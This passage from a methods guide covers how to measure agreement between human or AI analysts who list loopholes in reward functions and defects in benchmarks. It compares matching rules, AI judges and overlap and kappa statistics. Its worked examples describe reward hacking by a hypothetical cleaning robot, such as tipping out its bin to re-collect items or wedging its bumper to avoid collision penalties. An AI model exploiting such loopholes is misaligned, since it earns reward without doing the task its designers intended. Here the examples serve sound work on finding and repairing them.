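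The matchers' overall rate of agreement doesn't reveal the problem either. A's and B's lists make 20 pairs. Both matchers rejected 14 of them and disagreed on the other six, so their verdicts agree 70% of the time. But most pairs in any two lists are unrelated, and rejecting them takes no skill. A more revealing measure is the number of matches both accepted divided by the number at least one accepted, which here is zero out of six.

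Discussion seems to help, but perhaps less than it appears to. When Hornbæk and Frøkjær's novices matched in teams after matching alone, their agreement appeared to improve and they were more satisfied with the result. But team members may agree only because they defer to the most confident one, and novices in the earlier research on merging lists gave way to each other too easily. Higher satisfaction therefore doesn't show that the matching was better.

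Hornbæk and Frøkjær's other project compared four matching techniques, using problem descriptions from three studies in which users thought aloud while working. Besides the solution and priority techniques, some of the novices used a model for structuring problem reports, and others used a classification called the User Action Framework. The technique also affected what people noticed in the text and which concerns they reported.

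Because the three groups disagreed, Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that a correct matching exists. If they are right, a fixed rule matters even more, because an agreement figure then has meaning only relative to a rule. Without one, the two matchers above cannot discover that they were answering different questions, and there is no standard for calling either one's matches wrong.

Matchers can also test a proposed repair to a reward function without training a robot. They write a short log of events for each finding and calculate the score before and after the repair. In a log for A1, the robot collects five items in 100 seconds, tips them out and collects them again in another 100. At +1 per item and −0.01 per second, it scores 4 for each round. If the counter is repaired so that it remembers items, the second round scores −1. In a log for B1, the robot dips one new can past the counter five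 times in ten seconds, which earns 4.9 before the repair and 0.9 after it. In a log for A3, the robot bins a phone and earns a point for it either way. The repair therefore removes A1 and B1 but leaves A3. This settles what the repair does, though people can still argue about whether it is the right one to use for matching. When matchers disagree over a pair and the reward function is available as code, a test like this is better evidence than a vote.

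### Word overlap and embeddings

Programs can compare lists far faster than people can, and the simplest ones count shared words. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that has language models carry out STPA, the hazard analysis based on unsafe control actions, and then compares the lists from different models. An early version treated two items as the same only if their identifiers were equal, and it reported 100% disagreement when the models had chosen different names for the same controller. The replacement reduces each item to its set of words, leaves out common ones such as "the", and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

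J(a, b) = words in both / words in either.

It accepts the pair with the highest similarity, then the next highest among the remaining items, and continues until no pair scores above 0.4.

This method finds no matches in the robot lists, and it gives its highest score to a pair that the fix test rejects. Without its common words, A4 becomes {knocks, vase, arm, bumper, misses} and B2 becomes {damage, done, touching, bumper, costs, nothing}. They share one word out of ten, for a similarity of 0.1. A2 becomes {wedges, bumper, nothing, registers}, which shares two words out of eight with B2 and scores 0.25. A1 and B1 share no content words, and neither do A3 and B4. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would therefore match only A2 with B2.

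Taking the best pair first can also reduce the number of matches. Suppose X1 scores 0.7 with Y1 and 0.6 with Y2, while X2 scores 0.6 with Y1 and 0.1 with Y2. The program pairs X1 with Y1, which leaves X2 with only Y2, and their score is below the threshold. Pairing X1 with Y2 and X2 with Y1 would have given two matches. Standard assignment algorithms avoid this problem by choosing the best set of pairs as a whole, but they can't correct bad similarity scores.

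An embedding model handles paraphrase better. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Keys and phones" and "valuables" should have a fairly high cosine even though they share no words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared their word-overlap matcher with an embedding matcher that accepted pairs above 0.5, the word-overlap match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints.

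Some of that gap must come from paraphrases that word overlap missed, but nobody labelled the pairs by hand, so how much is unknown. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human-expert baseline. They describe the embedding rate as an upper bound that any matcher should approach, but a matcher that accepted every possible pair would come closest to it. Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, and two hazards in the same system often share a topic. "The bumper registers contact that did no damage" and "the bumper misses contact that did damage" would probably have a high cosine, although they are opposite faults. The thresholds are also on different scales, so 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other aren't equally strict, and moving either would change the gap.

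A looser matcher accepts more pairs, whether or not they are real matches. To show that it is also more accurate, researchers need a sample of pairs that people have labelled without seeing the program's output. They can then measure the program's sensitivity (the share of real matches it accepts) and its specificity (the share of unrelated pairs it rejects). Until someone has measured both, embeddings are best used to propose candidate pairs, where a false match adds only a little reading time.

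### AI judges

A language model can read two findings and apply the matching rule directly. To test how much the choice of model matters, Tu and colleagues had three models judge the same 247 pairs, each consisting of a finding and an expert issue. The models labeled each pair aligned, partial or unrelated. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on 87.9% of pairs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 81.4%, and Gemini and Sonnet on 79.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

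That is fairly good agreement, but the remaining disagreement still affects the headline result. Together, the five auditing models found 20 of the 24 expert issues exactly according to Gemini, 19 according to GPT-5.4 and 17 according to Sonnet. Including partial matches, the totals were 23, 24 and 23. The judges mostly agreed on whether a finding was in the right area but differed on whether it identified the exact fault, the distinction a designer most needs when planning a repair. All three judges were also auditors, so each judged some of its own findings.

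Agreement between judges is higher when one of the lists is an answer key. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into scientific papers and had three AI judges decide whether each AI review had caught them. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. This task is easier than matching two free-text lists because every error has a known place and description. Many verdicts were also simple because two of the reviewing systems caught almost none of the errors. Unanimous judges weren't always confident, since they split in only 6.5% of cases but 34.9% went to a further check with the full paper, mostly because the panel was unsure. That check reversed 2.7% of all verdicts, though its judge was a model that had already been on the panel.

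Judges that agree with each other can still share a mistake, so a study also needs human labels. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether a reported security flaw matched a known one. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other every time, and the judge agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, it had rejected a real match. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one false match. A strict judge like this one makes analysts appear to agree less than they do and makes more loopholes appear to remain undiscovered.

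Many studies check only the accepted matches, because there are few of them. Tu and colleagues did this for the exact matches behind their main figure and found no false matches. This check can catch false matches but not missed ones, which are among the many pairs the judge rejected. A validation sample should therefore include rejected pairs, particularly those that passed the candidate filter.

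The thesis on feedback sampled both kinds of comparison it needed: 332 pairs of AI and human feedback and 428 pairs of human feedback. Annotations of the matches agreed 89.8% of the time. Their F1 score against the majority view was 88.7%, a measure that falls with both missed and false matches. Including pairs of human texts was sensible because a judge might match two texts in an AI's style more readily than two texts in different people's styles. A study of AI and human analysts should report the judge's error rate for each combination of authors.

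When most pairs are unrelated, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, far too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It was right on 92.7% of them, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Suppose a judge with those rates compares two lists of 20 loopholes that have 10 in common. Of the 400 pairs, 10 are real matches, and the judge accepts about 9 of them. It also accepts 3.2% of the other 390, about 12 more, so over half of its reported matches are false even though it labels nearly every pair correctly.

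If the error rates are known, a formula can correct the total. Kim and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from the analysis of imperfect diagnostic tests:

true share of matches = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the judge reports about 21.2 matches in 400 pairs, or 5.3%. The correction gives (0.053 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.025, which matches the true share of 10 in 400. However, the formula can't identify which matches are false, so the corrected total is enough for an average but not for a detection table. The result also depends heavily on the specificity, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Kim and colleagues' specificity corresponds to three false matches among 94 unrelated pairs, and one or two more would have changed the correction a great deal. They included this uncertainty when they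 estimated that 5.1% of pairs between an AI and a human reviewer matched, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared people and language models at qualitative coding, which means assigning categories to passages of text. An expert who didn't know who had produced each result rated the best model about level with the best human coder. For several categories, the human coders agreed with one another, but the expert preferred the model's interpretation. Matching loopholes is a different task, but people doing it could also share a habit, such as rejecting any pair with different wording. When an AI judge disagrees with the human labels, a third person should decide between the verdicts without knowing the source of each. Researchers should not automatically count the disagreement as the judge's error.

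For lists of the size that two or three analysts produce, it is sensible to use embeddings and shared reward terms to find candidate pairs, have an AI model judge each pair, and have two people check all the accepted matches and a sample of the rejected ones. Models released since these studies may match more accurately, but a new judge on a new kind of list still needs to be checked against its own labelled sample.

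### Reporting a range across matchers

Reasonable matchers differ, so an agreement figure depends partly on who did the matching. Researchers can run several matchers under the same written rule and publish the result from each. BenchGuard would then report that the five auditors together recovered 71% to 83% of the expert issues as exact matches, depending on which judge did the matching, rather than giving 83% as the headline figure.

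The range should reflect differences between matchers only, so each matching rule needs its own range. If one end comes from matching by fix and the other from matching by category, readers can't tell whether the matchers disagreed or followed different rules. The range should also include only matchers that perform acceptably on the labelled sample. The word-overlap program would extend the robot range down to zero, but only because it can't recognise a paraphrase.

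The range of percentages from different matchers isn't a confidence interval, and a narrow range can still be wrong. Three language models with similar training may all miss the same kind of match, so at least one matcher should be a person. The report should also give the number of matches that every matcher accepted, because two matchers can reach the same percentage by accepting entirely different pairs.

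Suppose three people match A's list with B's. The first accepts A1–B1, A3–B4 and A4–B2, and gets three shared loopholes out of six. The second rejects A1–B1, thinking the two need different repairs, and gets two out of seven. The third accepts the same pairs as the first but also matches A2 with B2, counting A2, A4 and B2 as one loophole, and gets three out of five. The study would report that agreement ranged from 29% to 60% and that all three people accepted two of the matches.

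When a study compares two structured enumeration methods, which method produces higher agreement matters more than how wide the ranges are. The researchers should use the same matchers for both methods and compare the methods under each matcher. If guide words produce higher agreement than a checklist under every matcher, it is fairly safe to conclude that guide words are more reliable, even if the two ranges overlap. If the order changes with the matcher, the study hasn't shown which method is more reliable.

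## Measuring overlap between open-ended lists

Once a matcher has decided which entries name the same loophole, a pair of lists comes down to three numbers. Let a be the number of distinct loopholes on A's list, b the number on B's, and s the number on both. For the robot lists, matched by fix, a = 5, b = 4 and s = 3. Three common measures of overlap need nothing else:

- The Jaccard index, already used for the robot lists, is shared over distinct loopholes, or s / (a + b − s). Here it is 3/6, or 50%.
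- The Dice coefficient is 2s / (a + b), twice the shared loopholes divided by the sum of the two lengths. Here it is 6/9, or 67%.
- The overlap coefficient is s / min(a, b), the shared loopholes divided by the length of the shorter list. Here it is 3/4, or 75%.

All three are 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For a single pair of lists, the Jaccard index J and the Dice coefficient D can each be calculated from the other, because D = 2J / (1 + J). Two papers that report 50% and 67% may therefore have found the same overlap, if the first used Jaccard and the second used Dice. Dice is also the harmonic mean of two fractions that are easier to picture, the share of A's findings that are on B's list (3/5) and the share of B's that are on A's (3/4). It can also be used to estimate coverage. Unlike kappa, none of these measures depends on how many loopholes both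 analysts missed.

### Two hospital teams

Published percentages don't always follow one of these formulas. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two hospital teams separately carry out the same failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, gives the full account. The teams came from two London teaching hospitals that shared management and antibiotic guidelines. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. Both examined how the hospitals gave the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin to adult inpatients.

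The researchers tried to keep everything else equal. They gave each team the same first and last steps of the process, the same ground rules and the same practice example (the members' journey to work), and led each team through four 90-minute meetings without joining the discussion. Each team drew a flowchart, listed the ways each step could fail, scored every failure by consensus and proposed remedies.

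The flowcharts were similar. Group 1 drew 8 main steps and 23 smaller ones, and group 2 drew 10 and 29. Each group then listed 50 potential failures, but only 17, such as a dose given at the wrong time, appeared on both lists. The members' jobs may explain part of the difference. Group 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while group 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews.

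The published agreement is 17%, which is 17 divided by the 100 entries on the two lists. The same counts also give higher figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published percentage | 17 / (50 + 50) | 17% |
| Jaccard index | 17 / (50 + 50 − 17) | 20.5% |
| Dice coefficient | (2 × 17) / (50 + 50) | 34% |
| Overlap coefficient | 17 / 50 | 34% |

The published calculation counts a shared failure once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so two identical lists would score only 50%. Shebl used the same calculation for the causes of failure (10 in common, from lists of 21 and 32, or 19%) and for the recommendations (9 in common, from lists of 26 and 39, or 14%). The corresponding Jaccard indices are 23% and 16%. Agreement between the teams is low by all of these formulas, since about two-thirds of the failures on each list were missing from the other.

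Some of the 17 matches are also loose. Group 1 listed a failure to check available culture results before treatment, which Shebl matched with group 2's failure to send a sample for culture. A reminder to read the results wouldn't get a sample sent, so these would probably count as separate failures under the fix test.

High overlap wouldn't have shown that the lists were complete. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists with the hospitals' incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses.

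Hospital failures differ from loopholes in many ways, so the teams' level of agreement may not carry over to reward functions, but the same arithmetic applies.

### Any-two agreement

With three or more analysts, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index for every pair and take the average. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, credit this measure, any-two agreement, to Hertzum and Jacobsen, who developed it for usability evaluators. Law and Hvannberg, in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, write it as

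any-two agreement = average of |Pi ∩ Pj| / |Pi ∪ Pj| over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

where n is the number of people and Pi is the set of problems that person i found.

BenchGuard's audit of ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, provides a worked example. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects found by the audit. Many of these prevent an agent from getting credit for correct work, which is the opposite of a loophole, but overlap is calculated the same way. Tu and colleagues recorded which defects each of five models found when they could also read a program that an agent had written for the task. The models were Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, x marks an exact match and p a partial one.

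| Task and defect | Flash | Pro | GPT | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Pearson's r confused with R² | x | x | x | x | x |
| 12: Chemical notation or drug names | x | x | x | x | x |
| 21: Wrong deforestation rate | x | x | x | x | x |
| 26: Singular or plural name | p | p | x | x | x |
| 29: Wrong input file | x | x | x | x | x |
| 31: Analysis method not specified | x | p | p | x | x |
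| 32: Wrong grouping | p | | x | x | x |
| 34: Infeasible requirement | x | x | x | x | x |
| 35: Output format not specified | x | x | x | x | x |
| 67: Wrong path for saving output | x | p | x | x | x |
| 78: Contaminated test data | | | | x | |
| 92: Column dimensions don't match | p | x | x | p | p |
| Exact matches | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The marks for task 9 follow from the models' reported recalls, which come out right only if all five found that defect. Counting exact matches only, Flash and GPT-5.4 share seven defects, and 11 defects are on at least one of their lists, so their Jaccard index is 7/11. Here are all ten pairs:

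| | Pro | GPT | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 6/9 | 7/11 | 8/11 | 8/10 |
| Pro | | 7/10 | 6/12 | 6/11 |
| GPT | | | 9/12 | 9/11 |
| Opus | | | | 10/11 |

They range from 50% to 91%, with a mean of about 71%.

The 71% figure is too high as an estimate of agreement between the models' full lists, because the detection table has rows only for confirmed defects. On the same 12 tasks, the models returned another 23, 8, 18, 12 and 16 findings that matched no confirmed defect, and Tu and colleagues did not publish a full comparison of these findings across models. If none of them match, Flash and GPT-5.4 share 7 findings out of 11 + 23 + 18 = 52, or 13%, and the mean over all ten pairs falls to about 18%. If as many match as the list lengths allow, the mean is about 65%. Both calculations leave out partial matches and assume that no model repeated itself.

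A researcher who only wants to know how far analysts agree about real defects can reasonably restrict the table to confirmed ones. But here the confirmed defects came from BenchGuard's own auditing, which favours defects that models of this kind find easily, so a defect that is hard for all of them was unlikely to appear in the table.

### How many analysts found each loophole

An average over pairs can hide how the findings are spread. Suppose three analysts each list four loopholes:

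| Pattern | Found by one | Found by two | Found by all three | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists are identical and the third shares nothing with them | 4 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| The same two loopholes are on every list | 6 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Each pair shares a different two loopholes | 0 | 6 | 0 | 33% |

The average is the same each time, but a designer would draw different conclusions. Two identical lists and one unrelated list suggest that the third analyst understood the job differently, or that the other two talked to each other. Two loopholes on every list are probably just easy to spot. It therefore helps to report how many loopholes exactly one analyst found, how many exactly two found, and so on up to all of them. For ScienceAgentBench, six defects were found by all five models, one by exactly four, three by exactly three, one by exactly two, and one by a single model.

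These counts are hard to compare across studies of different sizes, because each added analyst makes it less likely that all of them will find a given loophole. Law and Hvannberg had 17 users in four countries test a website for sharing educational material. Of the 88 problems they analysed, 41 occurred with only one user, 21 with two, and none with more than nine. With 17 users, the lack of any problem common to all of them is only weak evidence of poor agreement.

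The detection rate, the average share of the pooled list that each person found, has the opposite problem, because it overstates agreement in small groups. Sauro notes in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that a lone evaluator always scores 100%, and that two evaluators with no problems in common still average 50%. Law and Hvannberg's three English-speaking users had a detection rate of 40% against their own pooled list but only 8% against the problems from all 17 users. Their any-two agreement was 9%. The 40% mostly reflects group size, since three people with no problems in common would have averaged 33%.

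### Unequal lists, duplicates and partial matches

The Jaccard index can't exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer. In one of Lewis and Sauro's studies, one evaluator reported 14 usability problems, another reported 26, and they had eight in common, so their Jaccard index was 8/32, or 25%. If the longer list had contained all 14 problems from the shorter one, the index would have been 14/26, or 54%.

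The overlap coefficient has no such ceiling, and gives these two evaluators 8/14, or 57%. But it can hide real differences. Flash pinpointed eight defects in ScienceAgentBench, all of them among the 11 that Opus pinpointed, so the overlap coefficient for that pair is 100%, even though Flash failed to pinpoint the other three. An analyst who reports only one obvious loophole will also often score 100%. When lists differ much in length, giving the share of each list that appears on the other is clearer. For Lewis and Sauro's evaluators, those shares are 57% of the shorter list and 31% of the longer.

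Researchers should merge duplicates within a list before counting its entries. In the hospital study, group 2 wrote three entries about doctors who fail to write the prescription, each in different circumstances, and Shebl matched all three with one entry from group 1. Her 17 matches join 18 of group 1's entries to 19 of group 2's. If each match counts as one failure, the lists have 49 and 48 distinct failures, and the Jaccard index is 17/80, or 21.3%, instead of 20.5%. The correction is small here because only two matches involved several entries. It could be large, in either direction, for an AI analyst that rewords the same loophole many times, because the repeats raise the share of its list that has a counterpart if the other list includes that loophole and lower it if not.

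Partial matches can make a bigger difference. One way to give them partial credit is to score each analyst 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. If xk and yk are two analysts' scores for loophole k, the Jaccard index becomes

sum of min(xk, yk) / sum of max(xk, yk).

When every match is scored one or zero, this is the ordinary index. For the five models on ScienceAgentBench, any-two agreement is 71% if partial matches count as misses, 82% if they get half credit and 93% if they get full credit. Half credit is an arbitrary choice. Full credit is especially generous when comparing analysts, because findings that partially match the same defect, as those of Flash, Opus and Sonnet do in task 92, need not be close to one another.

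### Weighting by severity

A designer may not mind if two analysts disagree about trivial loopholes, as long as they agree about the dangerous ones. She can give each loophole a weight and divide the total weight of the shared loopholes by the total weight of all distinct loopholes on the two lists, though she has to decide how to set the weights.

The hospital teams scored every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the three scores into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The shared failures account for 32% of group 1's total points (1,165 of 3,589) and 39% of group 2's (4,518 of 11,585). Without weighting, 36% of group 1's entries and 38% of group 2's had a counterpart in the other list, so the teams agreed no better about where the risk lay than about what could go wrong.

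The two teams also weighted failures differently. They gave no shared failure the same risk priority number. For example, group 1 scored giving the drug to the wrong patient at 12, and group 2 scored it at 168. Their top-five lists had no failures in common, although three of those ten failures had a counterpart further down the other team's list. A weighted index based on either team's scores would partly measure how that team used the scale.

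Multiplying the scores adds another problem, as Shebl and colleagues explain in their follow-up. The scales rank failures, but the steps between scores aren't necessarily equal, so a product of three scores has no clear meaning. For example, a failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising each severity by one point changes the products to 256 and 216.

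A simpler approach is to have someone who didn't take part grade each loophole in the merged list as severe or not, without seeing who found it, and to report agreement on the severe ones separately. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) split their results by severity in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*. Four evaluators watched the same recordings of people using a piece of software, and 41% of the severe problems were found by all four, compared with 20% of all 93 problems. A single weighted figure would have hidden both the higher agreement on severe problems and how much disagreement remained.

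### How uncertain the figure is

Studies usually report any-two agreement without a margin of error, and Lewis and Sauro note that nobody has published a standard error for it. Researchers can estimate the margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, allowing repeats, recalculate the agreement, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval, which reflects variation only in the units they resample.

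The findings are the easiest thing to resample. Treating the 83 distinct failures from the hospital study as independent draws gives an interval of roughly 12% to 29% around the 20.5%. But this only estimates how the figure might have varied if the same two teams had faced other failures of the same kind. Agreement might have been much higher or lower with another two teams, or with the same teams examining a different process. The study covered only one pair of teams and one process, so it can't be used to estimate either kind of variation. The findings also aren't fully independent, since an analyst who thinks of one way to fool a robot's bumper will tend to think of others.

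With more analysts, it is possible to see how much depends on who took part. Leaving out one model at a time from the ScienceAgentBench table gives these results:

| Model left out | Any-two agreement of the other four |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% |

The ten pairs aren't independent observations, because each model is in four of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lowers the overlap in all four of its pairs, so the average rises by almost seven points without it. The jackknife, a standard method for estimating standard errors, recomputes the average with each model left out in turn. The standard error is the square root of (n − 1)/n times the sum of the squared deviations of these averages from their mean, where n is the number of models. It is about 7 percentage points, which means a margin of roughly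 15 points either way, but with only five models this is at best a rough guide.

A claim about a structured enumeration method has to hold for new analysts and new reward functions, so a study of one should resample both:

1. Draw reward functions with repeats, and keep every list that belongs to each one drawn.
2. Draw analysts with repeats. If the same people examined every reward function, use the same draw of people throughout.
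3. Calculate the Jaccard index for each pair of analysts on each reward function. Skip any pair that consists of one analyst drawn twice, since it would always score 100%.
4. Average over the pairs for each reward function, and then over the reward functions, so that one with many loopholes doesn't dominate.

If two analysts both return an empty list, their index is 0/0. The researchers should decide beforehand whether to count such cases as agreement or exclude them, and report how often they occurred. To compare two methods, they should calculate the difference between them within each resample. Resampling can't make up for a very small study. With three analysts, there are only ten different resamples, and three of those consist of one analyst repeated three times.

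### Which figures to report

The detection table is the most useful thing to publish, along with the matching rule and the findings nobody confirmed, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. Any-two agreement is the best main figure for the summary because it means the same thing for two analysts as for ten. The summary should also include the agreement for the lowest and highest pairs, the length of each list, the number of loopholes that exactly one, exactly two and all analysts found, and an interval with a note on what the researchers resampled. If there are partial matches, it should give the main figure with and without them. It can omit Dice and the overlap coefficient, because readers can calculate both for any pair from the list lengths and the number of loopholes shared.

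## Chance-corrected agreement and the loopholes nobody listed

Two analysts can share findings by luck. If a reward function offered only ten possible loopholes and each analyst picked five blindly, they would share two or three on average, and their Jaccard index would be about a third. Overlap measures make no allowance for this. Cohen's kappa does, by subtracting the agreement that luck would produce. It starts from a table that sorts every case two raters have judged:

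| | B answers yes | B answers no |
|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | a | b |
| A answers no | c | d |

With N = a + b + c + d cases, the observed agreement is the share of cases on which the raters gave the same answer:

p_o = (a + d) / N.

The expected agreement takes each rater's number of yeses as given and supposes that they answered independently:

p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N².

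Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two researchers decided whether each of 52 customer comments was about the appearance of a website. Both answered yes for 3 comments and no for 47, and one of them alone answered yes for the other 2. They agreed on 96% of the comments, but they would have agreed on 86% by chance because nearly every answer was no. Kappa is the 10.4 points of agreement above chance divided by the 14.3 points possible, or 0.73.

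### The cell that an open list leaves unknown

The 52 comments existed before anyone rated them, so the researchers could count the ones for which both raters answered no. Analysts who write open-ended lists of loopholes don't start from a fixed set of items. Cell a of the agreement table holds the loopholes on both lists, and cells b and c hold those on only one. Cell d should hold the loopholes that both analysts missed or rejected, but neither list records them.

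Lewis and Sauro put a zero in that cell, because a pooled list contains only what somebody found. They add that Hertzum and Jacobsen considered kappa for their usability evaluators and decided it would not work. A zero in cell d does rule it out, as another way of writing the formula makes clear:

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

When d, the count of loopholes neither analyst listed, is zero, kappa can never be positive. Its numerator is then −2bc, where b and c are the counts of loopholes listed by only the first analyst and only the second. Two lists of 50 loopholes with 49 in common would have a kappa of −0.02.

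Any other value for d is a guess, and the guess matters a great deal. The two hospital teams shared 17 failures, and each listed 33 that the other did not. Here is their kappa for different numbers of failures that neither team listed:

| Listed by neither team (d) | Total (N) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | −0.66 |
| 64 | 147 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 183 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,083 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 10,083 | 0.34 |

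The teams' lists are the same in every row. As d grows, the terms that contain it swamp the rest, and the formula approaches

2ad / [d(2a + b + c)] = 2a / (2a + b + c),

which is the Dice coefficient, 34/100 for the hospital teams. Hripcsak and Rothschild published this result in 2005 in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*. They were writing about tasks such as searching the internet, where nobody can count the documents that two searches both left out. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, checked the limit with a table in which a = 227, b = 31 and c = 50. Kappa was 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and climbed towards the Dice value of 0.849 as he raised that number to almost 40,000.

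Hripcsak and Rothschild's other example, marking phrases in a text, is closer to listing loopholes. A document has a fixed length, but as Evans explains, raters begin and end their phrases in different places, so the number of possible phrases is still unknown. The boundaries between loopholes are also unclear. "The robot bins keys" and "the robot bins keys that have fallen behind the sofa" could be one candidate or two. For such tasks, Hripcsak and Rothschild suggest the Dice coefficient, which they call "positive specific agreement". *Social tagging in the life sciences* uses it to compare different people's tags for the same document, because the number of tags they didn't choose is also indefinite.

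Chance correction makes almost no difference if there are thousands of candidates, so Dice is good enough. It makes a large difference if there are only a few dozen, but calculating it requires knowing how many candidates there are.

### Why an estimated total doesn't help

A researcher might try to estimate the total and fill in cell d by subtraction. The usual estimate from two lists multiplies their lengths and divides by the number of shared findings. For the hospital teams it gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The table above shows that this is also where their kappa is zero, and the match is no coincidence. Kappa is zero exactly when ad = bc, which means that d = bc/a. The total is then

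N = a + b + c + bc/a = (a + b)(a + c) / a,

which is the product of the two lengths over the shared count.

The estimate of the total number of loopholes assumes that an analyst is no more or less likely to find a loophole if the other has found it, which means that the two agree only as often as chance would predict. Putting this total into the formula for kappa therefore always gives zero, even for two lists of 50 with 49 in common. The zero follows from the assumption and doesn't measure how well the analysts agree.

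If the hospitals knew from another source that 300 failures were possible, kappa would be 0.21, so the teams would have agreed more often than chance predicts. The estimate of 147 would have been less than half the real number. In general, the estimate is too low if kappa over all the real failures is above zero. This comparison works only if kappa and the estimate count the same things. An estimate of coverage counts only real loopholes, but a researcher calculating kappa may also want to count bad ideas that both analysts considered and rejected.

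### Closing the list

Kappa becomes usable when the researchers fix the cases before the search begins and every analyst has to answer yes or no to each. A structured enumeration method often supplies the cases. The cleaning robot's reward function has three terms (items, time and collisions), and a hazard and operability study has eleven guide words, which makes a grid of 33 cells. For each cell, an analyst answers whether the robot could score well through that deviation without doing its job. A's and B's findings might fit into the grid like this:

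| Cell | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Items, "more" | | B1: the counter pays twice for an item |
| Items, "reverse" | A1: it tips out the bin | |
| Items, "part of" | A5: it tears up paper | |
| Items, "other than" | A3: it bins keys and phones | B4: valuables count as litter |
| Time, "no" | | B3: it switches itself off |
| Collisions, "no" | A2: it wedges the bumper; A4: its arm hits a vase | B2: damage away from the bumper costs nothing |

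Both analysts tick the same two cells, each ticks two more that the other does not, and both leave 27 empty. They agree on 29 of the 33 cells, or 88%. Chance agreement would be 79%, so kappa is 0.43.

That figure measures agreement about where the loopholes are, not what they are. If A had thought of the wedged bumper but not the arm, he and B would still both tick "collisions, no", and the grid would count this as agreement even though the two loopholes need different repairs. The opposite error occurs with A1 and B1. One repair removes both, but the analysts ticked different cells because A pictured litter coming back out of the bin and B pictured a count that was too high. The best precaution is to have analysts write out the finding behind every tick. A matcher can then apply the usual matching rule inside each cell that both ticked, and the researchers can publish the share of those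 cells in which the analysts had at least one loophole in common.

Larger cells make false agreement more likely. If a study asks for one yes or no per environment, as it might for the 49 software-repair tasks that Rajan audited, two analysts agree whenever each finds any flaw in a task, even if the flaws differ. Wang and colleagues' 30 checklist questions are narrower but have the same weakness.

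The STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues closes the list in another way. Before the language model looks for unsafe control actions, the tool creates a slot for each combination of a control action and one of the four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill every slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip any. But a useful measure of agreement also requires slots with a question that analysts sometimes answer with no. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool's own design, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. If another analyst did the same, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance would both be 100%, and kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

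The slots also have to be the same for every analyst. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224 unsafe control actions for the same design, because each model first draws its own diagram of what controls what, and the tool makes slots from that diagram. Tetteh and colleagues point out that such counts have no common denominator. A study of agreement would have to give every analyst the same diagram, so it would not measure disagreement about how to draw it.

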